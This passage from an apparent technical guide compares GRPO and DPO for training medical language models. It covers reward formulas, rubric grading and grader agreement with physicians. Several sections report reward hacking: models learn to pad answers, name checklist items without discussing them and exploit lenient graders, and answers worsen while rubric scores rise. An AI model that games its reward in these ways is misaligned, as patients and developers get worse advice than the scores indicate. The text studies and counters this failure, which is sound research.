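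The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. If a token in the best answer starts with a probability of 0.40, the batch raises that probability until it reaches 0.48, where the first term becomes constant. For a token in the worst answer with the same starting probability, the batch stops lowering it at 0.32. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so ρ was still 1 and the clip had no effect.

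They estimate the KL term for each token as π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, which is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and 0.4 under the policy, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. Multiplied by their β of 0.04, the penalty is less than 0.01.

PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a critic, also called a value model, which Shao and colleagues describe as typically about as large as the policy. The critic uses a lot of memory and is hard to train, because it must predict the reward at every token although the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the group's average reward. Tanna and Jindal found that PPO became unstable within 31 steps in all four configurations they tried, and they attribute the instability to the value model. They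 limit this finding to their own setup, which used one GPU and a batch size of one.

### When the scores are equal, or nearly equal

Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, whether its answers differ a lot or hardly at all:

| Rewards in the group | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 |
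| 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | +0.58 (three times), −1.73 | +0.025 (three times), −0.075 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a score difference of 0.1 pushes the model away from the lowest-scoring answer more strongly than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics does in the first row. If a grading model produced the scores, that 0.1 may be just noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference.

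*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division and also corrects a bias in favour of long wrong answers. The original formula averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a 400-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 100-token wrong answer.

Division also gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates this effect for large groups with right-or-wrong rewards. If the model is right with probability p, division multiplies the value of a small improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This multiplier is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 99%. The extra weight may be welcome in medicine, although the guide treats it as a flaw. If a model recommends a dangerous drug once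 in a hundred answers, that error is worth correcting. Division therefore seems easier to defend when the reward comes from a reliable answer key than from a noisy score.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, and such groups are common when questions are easy. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, every answer will be right in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If all eight answers wrongly recommend antibiotics for the resident, each has an advantage of zero, so training on that group doesn't correct the mistake.

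Developers deal with these groups in several ways. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Lingdan-V2*, trained models to write herbal prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. When all eight rewards for a question were equal, they resampled the answers up to five times. Resampling takes computing time and does not help with a question the model always fails. *MedGuardBench* (2026), which covers the safety of medicines for individual patients, in that case replaces the worst answer in the group with a reference answer that receives the full reward. It also divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own, so tiny differences within a group are no longer magnified. For open-ended medical questions, *ConRub-Med* (2026) breaks exact ties by having a judge compare the tied answers in pairs. This recovers a training signal when the answers really differ, but when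 they are equally good, the judge may add only its own preferences.

### From exact match to graded scores

The simplest clinical reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. This works well for a diagnosis or an exam question with one correct answer, but badly for a prescription with ten ingredients, because almost every attempt would score 0 and most groups would have no variance in their scores. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore recommends that a reward for GRPO give partial credit and assign different scores to answers that differ in quality.

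Hua and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's herbs and the physician's as 2 × matches / (herbs in the model's prescription + herbs in the physician's). If the physician chose ten herbs and the model chose eight, with six in common, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. This score had a weight of 0.9. A correctly formatted answer added 0.1, and very long answers lost points.

On 4,348 private cases of digestive disease, the largest model's overlap score rose from 35.1 after SFT to 52.8 after GRPO. The share of its herbs that matched the physician's barely changed (52.0% before GRPO, 51.8% after), but the model named 55.4% of the physician's herbs, up from 27.1%. These figures imply that the SFT model named roughly half as many herbs as the physicians, and the GRPO model about as many. Much of the gain therefore came from writing longer prescriptions. On a public benchmark the gain was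 smaller, from 30.9 to 37.0.

The reward did not depend on doses. The average dose error for matching herbs fell in two of the three models but rose slightly in the third, from 5.81 to 6.01. Doses need a graded score, since under exact match, 9.5 mg and 95 mg would be equally wrong when the reference is 10 mg. One possible rule gives the full reward within 10% of the reference and reduces it steadily to zero at 50%, so 10.5 mg scores 1, 13 mg scores 0.5, and 20 mg scores 0. A tenfold overdose needs a separate penalty because 100 mg also scores 0. A clinician should set the tolerance for each drug.

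Rewarding format alone makes answers easy for software to read but does not teach a model medicine. In *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) trained a small model on six sets of questions about medical images. They rewarded one version only for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. Its average accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 59.8% after SFT. Accuracy on individual sets changed much more, from a gain of 13 points on one to a loss of 10 on another, even though the reward did not depend on whether the answers were correct.

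Tanna and Jindal scored answers to exam questions by combining a language model's judgement (weight 0.6), the overlap of medical concepts with the reference answer (0.3), and a penalty for padding and repetition (0.1). After GRPO, 70.0% of their 3.8-billion-parameter model's answers exactly matched the key, compared with 68.0% after SFT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was 66.7% without the concept overlap and 59.2% without the judge. The judge's part of the formula is meant to reward high marks but measures only how certain the judge is of its mark, so an answer the judge is sure deserves 0 out of 5 gets the same reward as one it is sure deserves 5. Developers can catch errors like this by testing the reward on a few deliberately terrible answers before training.

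The exact weights given to a reward's components may matter less than which components it includes. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a paper on writing reports of rare diseases, repeated GRPO with four sets of weights for the reward's six components, and the average scores differed by only 1.03 points. Removing the component that rewarded citing the source article's identifier lowered the score for recognising what was new about a case by 3.3 points.

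### Paying for the reasoning as well as the answer

A reward based only on the outcome also gives credit for right conclusions reached by mistake. Suppose one answer withholds antibiotics from the resident because bacteria that cause no symptoms seldom do harm, and another withholds them because it has misread the culture as negative. Both receive a reward of 1. Since every token shares the answer's advantage, training reinforces the misreading along with the conclusion. An answer gets no extra reward for explaining the exceptions or admitting doubt.

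One response is to reward smaller decisions. *MedUPS* (Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues, 2026) divided 5,535 reports of uncommon cases into 21,874 decision points. At each one, the model is given the case so far and must name the next step, such as a test or a referral. A language model scores the reply for correctness, support in the record, detail and completeness. GRPO raised the largest model's accuracy on unseen cases from 55.2% to 66.7%. The language model that scored replies in training also judged the test, with a stricter prompt, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. The reports also record the doctors' actual decisions, which were not always right.

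Another response is to compare the model's whole chain of reasoning with a reference chain. Gulluk and Gevaert converted each step into a vector and measured how closely the two sequences matched, allowing for different lengths. Rewarding only format and correct answers gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, and adding the similarity score raised it to 68.9%. Other language models had written and checked the reference chains, so the score measures similarity to their reasoning, not a doctor's. Valid reasoning that differed from the reference would also receive a lower score.

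A reward for process can also compensate for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a model earns 1 for the right diagnosis and up to 0.2 for using measurements well. If all four answers in a group are wrong but one uses the measurements well, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that wrong answer an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *X-RAGENT*, prevent this with a gate. Their model reads chest X-rays and can call on tools, for example to enlarge part of the image. Its reward is:

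format score + accuracy × (1 + bonus for consistent measurements − cost of tool calls)

Accuracy is 0 or 1, so a wrong diagnosis cancels everything in the brackets. They tested several versions of the reward on 2,500 questions that they had kept out of training:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 67.2% |
| Answer and format | 69.4% |
| Answer, format, measurements and tool cost, without the gate | 69.8% |
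| The same, with the gate | 71.7% |

Without the gate, the two process terms together added almost nothing. The gate has a drawback, however. When every diagnosis in a group is wrong, the rewards again don't vary, except for differences in format. Gulluk and Gevaert's similarity score worked without a gate, perhaps because their reference chains end with the correct answer, so an answer that follows one closely is usually right. A gate matters most when a model can earn the process reward regardless of its final answer.

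### Choosing between DPO and GRPO

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pairs of answers with a judgement on each pair | Questions, and a way to score any answer |
| Computing | Processes a fixed set of answers | Writes and scores new answers throughout training |
| Exploration | Learns from the collected answers only | Can reinforce good answers nobody collected, if the model sometimes writes them |
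| Typical failure | Preferred answers lose probability | Groups without variance, sudden collapse |
| Effect of a flawed judgement | Teaches the error in the affected pairs | Lets the model find and repeat whatever the flaw rewards |

Whether to use GRPO usually depends on the data available. Hua and colleagues' training run used 40,000 prompts with eight answers each, or 320,000 answers before any resampling. At the ClinAlign physicians' average of 57 seconds per task, scoring them by hand would have taken about 5,000 hours, and training would have had to pause while each batch was scored. GRPO therefore needs an automatic score. If the only expert signal is a set of comparisons, a developer can fit a reward model to them, but GRPO will then reinforce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly as readily as answers that deserve their high scores.

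Disagreement between experts also affects GRPO when the answer key is one doctor's decision. Hua and colleagues compared training sets with prescriptions from 1, 5, 10 and 20 physicians. The reward rose most with one physician and less with each larger group, and changing the settings did not fix the problem with ten. Similar patients had received different prescriptions, so the model had no consistent target. The final training data came from six physicians, which made training more stable but also means the model learned the habits of very few doctors.

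The best-known warning against GRPO in a specialist field comes from statistics. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, adapted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the two methods after SFT. Only one version of their SFT model, which they call v2, received both:

| Training | School maths | Statistics | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.5% | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| GRPO, first configuration | 55.4% | 40.1% | 39.9% |
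| GRPO, second configuration | 54.0% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| GRPO, third configuration | 57.2% | 40.1% | 35.3% |
| DPO | 57.9% | 40.1% | 40.3% |

Zeng and Huang concluded that GRPO was too sensitive to its settings and chose DPO. The losses in maths and science support their concern. The gains in statistics do not distinguish the methods, because 0.35 points is a single question on the 287-question test. DPO did not improve this model much either. Its clearest gains, such as a rise from 54.6% to 59.0% in maths, were in other SFT models, and Zeng and Huang did not try GRPO on those.

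The training data may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage. SFT had already trained this model on the statistics and maths questions that GRPO then used, along with their answers, so the model was likely to produce many groups with equal rewards. DPO used pairs that had not been part of SFT. When Zeng and Huang applied the second GRPO configuration to an earlier SFT model that had not trained on those questions, all three scores rose slightly. The three configurations differed only in the size of the LoRA matrices and the mixture of data, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of the reward or group size. The statistics preferences also came from Gemini rather than from statisticians.

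Other studies also found that GRPO can be fragile. Tanna and Jindal's 7-billion-parameter model collapsed between steps 250 and 500 in every configuration they tried, although their smaller models did not. *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (2025) kept GRPO stable for 3,500 steps, but only with several safeguards. Training became unstable after about 600 steps without reward smoothing, and after about 1,700 without a higher upper clipping limit.

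The ranking of the two methods varies between studies, though. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, GRPO did best on automatic measures while DPO collapsed. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not about medicine, found that DPO did slightly better than GRPO (a success rate of 21% against 18%) on a task where the model only had to rank plans. Given StatLLaMA's results, it makes sense to budget for several GRPO runs and test general skills after each, rather than rule the method out.

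DPO is the sensible default when doctors have compared answers and no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. GRPO is worth the extra work when software can check most of what matters, such as a diagnosis, a calculation or a dose. A small trial before training can show whether GRPO is likely to work. The developer samples eight answers to each of a few hundred questions, scores them, and counts the groups in which all eight answers got the same score. A doctor then reads some pairs with different scores and says which answer is better. If the doctor often disagrees with the score, the reward needs fixing. If most groups contain only wrong answers, the model needs more SFT first. Wang and colleagues' model scored 59.8% with GRPO alone and 64.4% with SFT alone.

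## Turning professional standards into a reward, and how models exploit it

For open-ended medical advice, the score used in GRPO often comes from a rubric. That score depends on the criteria, the grading model's verdicts and the formula that combines the verdicts into one number. A model in training can exploit a flaw in any of the three.

### From criteria to a number

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a common format. Each criterion has a text and a number of points, which is negative for things an answer should not do. An invented rubric for the nursing-home resident might look like this:

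| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against antibiotics | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Lists the symptoms that should prompt a call to the doctor | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains that bacteria without symptoms seldom do harm | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a precautionary course of antibiotics | −8 | Not met | Met |

An answer's score is usually the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points. Answer A scores 15/18, or 0.83, and answer B scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 8)/18, or 0.11. Without the last criterion, B would score 0.56 even though it prescribes antibiotics the resident does not need.

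Some developers instead give credit for avoiding the bad behaviour and divide by the total of all the points, ignoring their signs. A then scores 23/26 (0.88) and B scores 10/26 (0.38). B's score looks better this way, but for any one question the two formulas differ only by a fixed shift and scale, which GRPO's usual advantage formula removes. This equivalence fails if the software raises negative totals to zero, because a bad answer and a terrible one then get the same reward.

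### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to test finished models. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians took part. The physicians wrote the criteria, and most apply to only one conversation each. Researchers can check a grading model against doctors by using the physicians' verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, which cover 34 shared "consensus" criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries and reports a median of 12 criteria per summary, with a range from 2 to 48.

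Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward for GRPO. Physicians had a much smaller part in this work. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, using reference answers in place of expert advice. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

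One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. An answer that repeats the patient's measurements, applies the formula correctly and then recommends the full 780 meets one essential criterion and one important one. Together these are worth 1.7 of the 5.3 points, so the answer scores 0.32 even though its advice could harm the patient.

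To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, through SFT | 20.4% |
| One overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| One overall mark, after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
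| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model was given a reference answer. Rubrics it wrote without the reference answer barely beat a simple comparison with that answer. Experts may therefore contribute as much by writing a good answer as by writing a list of criteria, and the answer is probably quicker to write.

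In all the rows with rubrics, the grading model read the whole list and gave one mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit aggregation*, while *explicit aggregation* uses a weighted sum. Implicit aggregation did best in their main tests. The labels made little difference, with one version scoring 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that models are poor at writing pitfalls because they have to anticipate how an answer will go wrong.

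GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the main tests, so some of the reported gains may come from answers that suit this one grader. Later work gives reasons to distrust GPT-4o-mini's grading.

### How well grading models agree with doctors

Researchers usually compare a grading model with physicians by its *macro-F1*, or balanced F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria really met that it found. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met". Because physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench cases as met, a grader that marked every case as met would usually be right, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

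On these cases GPT-4.1 scores about 0.71, which *Does the Citation Matter?* reproduced on a sample of 3,000. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.65 for the average physician. Grading models thus agree with doctors roughly as well as doctors agree with each other. That is a low standard, given how often the physicians disagreed, and the models do not always meet it. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, also tested graders on 52 of the original English cases. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728.

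### What physicians' edits added in ClinAlign

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on the rubrics their physicians had reviewed. They trained other versions on GPT-5.1's unedited drafts and on rubrics built from reusable principles. The table shows the scores on HealthBench Hard (a difficult subset), the full HealthBench, and two parts of LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

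| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts after physicians' edits | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Reusable principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Reusable principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

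The principles extend the physicians' work to questions they never saw. Lyu and colleagues grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the reader's expertise and the type of task. When a serious question can't be settled without an examination, one principle is to say so and avoid giving a definite diagnosis or dose. GPT-5.1 selects the principles that fit a new question and turns them into criteria.

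On HealthBench Hard, the model gained 22.0 points, 16.0 of them with the draft rubrics, before any physician had edited them. The edits added 1.7. The drafts also used physicians' judgments, because GPT-5.1 was given the answer they had preferred. Lyu and colleagues did not test drafts written without that information, so the value of the physicians' votes is unknown. The edits added more on the full HealthBench, 4.1 of the 10.4 points gained up to that stage.

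Reasoning improved much less than the Hard score. It did not change with the drafts and was 5.5 points higher in the final version. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, gaining 18.4 points on HealthBench Hard and 4.9 on reasoning. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their method mainly makes answers more helpful and safer. The best reasoning score came with the physicians' edits, but so did a lower score for safety and ethics. The table has one score per version, so chance could explain differences of a few points.

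Qwen3-32B graded the answers during training. Lyu and colleagues chose it because its verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 87.6% of 11,446 judgements, compared with 76.4% for the 4-billion-parameter version. This comparison did not measure agreement with physicians.

### When the grading model gives credit too easily

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving the quality that developers wanted it to measure. A model can do this without intending to. If the grading model rewards vague answers, training makes them more likely.

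In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical questions with model-generated rubrics, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

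Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the answers had just begun to earn credit were rejected by all three panel members. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. When the team trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak grader, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

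The measure includes only new credit, so it might rise just because the model has run out of real improvements. HealthBench scores are separate evidence that the answers got worse. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The two graders look much more alike in an ordinary test. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers, the weak grader had a macro-F1 of 76.3 out of 100 and the strong one 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the panel agrees with doctors no more closely than the strong grader does. The four-point gap on a fixed set of answers became a large one in training, where the model can learn to give answers that the grader misjudges.

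Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and sorted the explanations into three types. The clinical examples below are invented:

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Advises against antibiotics and names three warning symptoms" | Advises against antibiotics and names only fever |
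| The grader reads in something the answer never states | 34.6% | "States that a pregnant woman with this result would need treatment" | "The right decision depends on the patient" |
| The answer is on the right topic but makes a different point | 29.4% | "Names pain on passing urine as a reason to call the doctor" | "Call the doctor if the urine changes colour" |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that rubric writers could split a criterion with two requirements into two criteria, and specify what does not count when a criterion depends on exact wording.

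In a real grading model, many such weaknesses act at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated them by planting one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward for answers with a chosen feature. Training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for answers that praised themselves, the score fell to 36.1, below its starting point. Bonuses for particular words or for good wishes did less damage, with final scores of 44.4 and 43.2, and the model never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular layout. Across their experiments, exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

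### A warning sign inside the model

Asking three leading models to grade every stage of training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalisation gap*, a measure that uses only the model being trained. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the model write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and record the average log-probability per token that it assigns to those answers. They then remove the rubric and recalculate the average for the same answers. The gap is the second average minus the first.

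If the averages were −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it (invented figures), the gap would be −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

In every run, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak grader, the gap peaked partway through training and then stalled or fell, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score.

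However, the gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it compares the model's answers with answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though the answers at that checkpoint had serious problems.

### Answers that satisfy the rubric and get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong medical grader with the untrained one. When the three panel models judged the answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings from 1 to 7 show what changed:

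| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content only 8.6%. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric lists, though also more chances to be wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

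The instructions to the judges without a rubric may have exaggerated the preference. These judges had to count false claims and mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Those instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they disfavour the kind of answer that the training produced. On HealthBench questions, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is for things an answer should avoid, the overall rating dropped much less (from 4.64 to 4.41).

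Doctors' answers also suggest that rubrics require more than good practice does. Zheng and colleagues gave each of their Chinese medical cases 30 criteria and had physicians answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded the answers, which met an average of 10.2 criteria. Some of the missing points were probably real omissions, but doctors also leave things out because the patient doesn't need them, and a rubric that mostly lists things to include gives no credit for that.

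### How easy criteria pay for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the problem lies less in the criteria than in adding them up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions, using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on its physician consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, which were not used in training.

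Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Much of the fall came early, with appropriateness dropping from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps in a repeat of the experiment. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped training within about 20 steps, which may have protected their model from this drop, but they did not measure appropriateness separately.

One test prompt is only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. One of them is that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

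In a sum, a criterion is worth the same number of points however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly that a patient needs emergency care takes clinical judgement that a small model may lack, whereas advice to drink plenty of water takes almost none. The model can therefore earn more by adding easy points than by improving its hardest decision. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring the change in reward on a scale of 100:

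| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the reward about as much as rewording the answer did. Inserting a name from the checklist into the text raised the reward about eight times as much as the deletion lowered it.

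The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it. In this invented rubric, a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C, who needs urgent medical assessment:

| Group | Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting care | Says the baby needs urgent assessment today | 5 | Met | Not met |
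| Getting care | Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 3 | Met | Met |
| Getting care | Says to note when the fever began | 3 | Met | Met |
| Getting care | Says to keep track of feeds and wet nappies | 3 | Met | Met |
| Comfort at home | Recommends light clothing | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Comfort at home | Recommends frequent feeds | 3 | Not met | Met |
| **Summed score** | | **20** | **14/20 = 0.70** | **15/20 = 0.75** |
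| **Grouped score** | | **20** | **14/20 = 0.70** | **6/20 = 0.30** |

With the sum, GRPO would reinforce answer B over answer A, although B never tells the parent to get help today. With groups, B also loses the nine points for the easier criteria about getting care because it omits that advice, so A scores much higher.

Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose the model meets each of the three easy criteria about getting care 90% of the time and gives the urgent advice 30% of the time, independently. In the sum, giving the urgent advice slightly more often adds 5/3 (about 1.7) times as much to the expected reward as the same increase for an easy criterion. With groups, it adds three times as much, because the model earns the group's 14 points only by meeting every criterion in it, and the urgent advice is the one it usually misses.

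The drawback is that an answer that recommends hospital for the baby but omits the nappies also gets nothing for that group. The researchers also tried partial credit within groups, which worked about equally well.

### What changing the formula achieved

ProRubric rewrites each group as a short description and ends it with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A model does this once, before training. The researchers compared it with several other changes to the reward:

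| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in groups, without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
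| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for staying on the question | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness, so length alone was not the cause. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, probably the first thing a developer would try, did not help either. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but the model had changed very little, so coverage was only 28.4.

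Grouping the criteria without rewriting them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. ProRubric raised it by 10.8 points, and the single overall mark matched that to within a tenth of a point. The overall mark is the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues described a year earlier, and it needs no groups or failure clauses. ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions. For medicine, the overall mark is the simpler option to try first, although it makes it harder to see why an answer scored badly.

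ProRubric's model still scores 17.3 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. One reason is that the reward still adds together the points from each group of criteria. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combines 32 criteria into four groups. Recognising the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, and listing possible causes is worth 118. An answer that treats the accident as non-urgent can therefore earn up to about 75% of the reward.

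Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to what rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criterion scores. The table partly supports both explanations. Adding one missing criterion, that the answer should address what the person asked and suit their situation, improved results with the ordinary sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 points gained from grouping. ProRubric with the extra criterion did better than either change alone. This criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness test measures, so the gain from adding it may overstate its general benefit.

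The size of the damage depends on the judge, and the judges in these experiments were models, not clinicians. The 28-point fall is based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades. The fall was 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna as judge and 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the one trained on the sum in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. Having clinicians compare even a few hundred answers from the two models blind would give a better idea of how much patients would lose.

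Rubrics can also be used to select answers for SFT. The same researchers ran SFT on a public set of 26,162 answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The resulting model had an appropriateness score of 66.3, above the untrained model, and about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric (35.1 against 34.7). But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's barely changed.

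Lyu and colleagues had less success with imitation. They ran SFT on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote while shown the rubrics, and the model improved on its training questions but made no lasting gain on new ones. Their set covered only 3,000 questions, which may explain the difference. A developer with a good rubric could reasonably try SFT on the best-scoring answers to many different questions before using the rubric as a reward, because a model that only imitates chosen answers can't learn to exploit the grader's mistakes by trial and error.

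## What happens to accuracy and to clinicians' ratings

To measure what preference training adds, researchers need to test the same SFT model before and after that training, on the same cases. Few medical studies do this, and two that do had different results. In one, DPO clearly improved on SFT in three of four kinds of task. In the other, neither DPO nor GRPO improved accuracy much, and specialists preferred the SFT model's answers to the GRPO model's.

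### DPO against SFT on four clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B. The classification task was to determine whether a patient description met the definition of a urinary tract infection, which requires both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. The clinical reasoning task was to answer licensing-exam questions without the multiple-choice options, and at least two physicians graded each answer against the key. The summarisation task was to condense a hospital discharge note into two or three sentences. The triage task was to determine whether a patient's message was urgent and whether a doctor or a medical assistant should reply.

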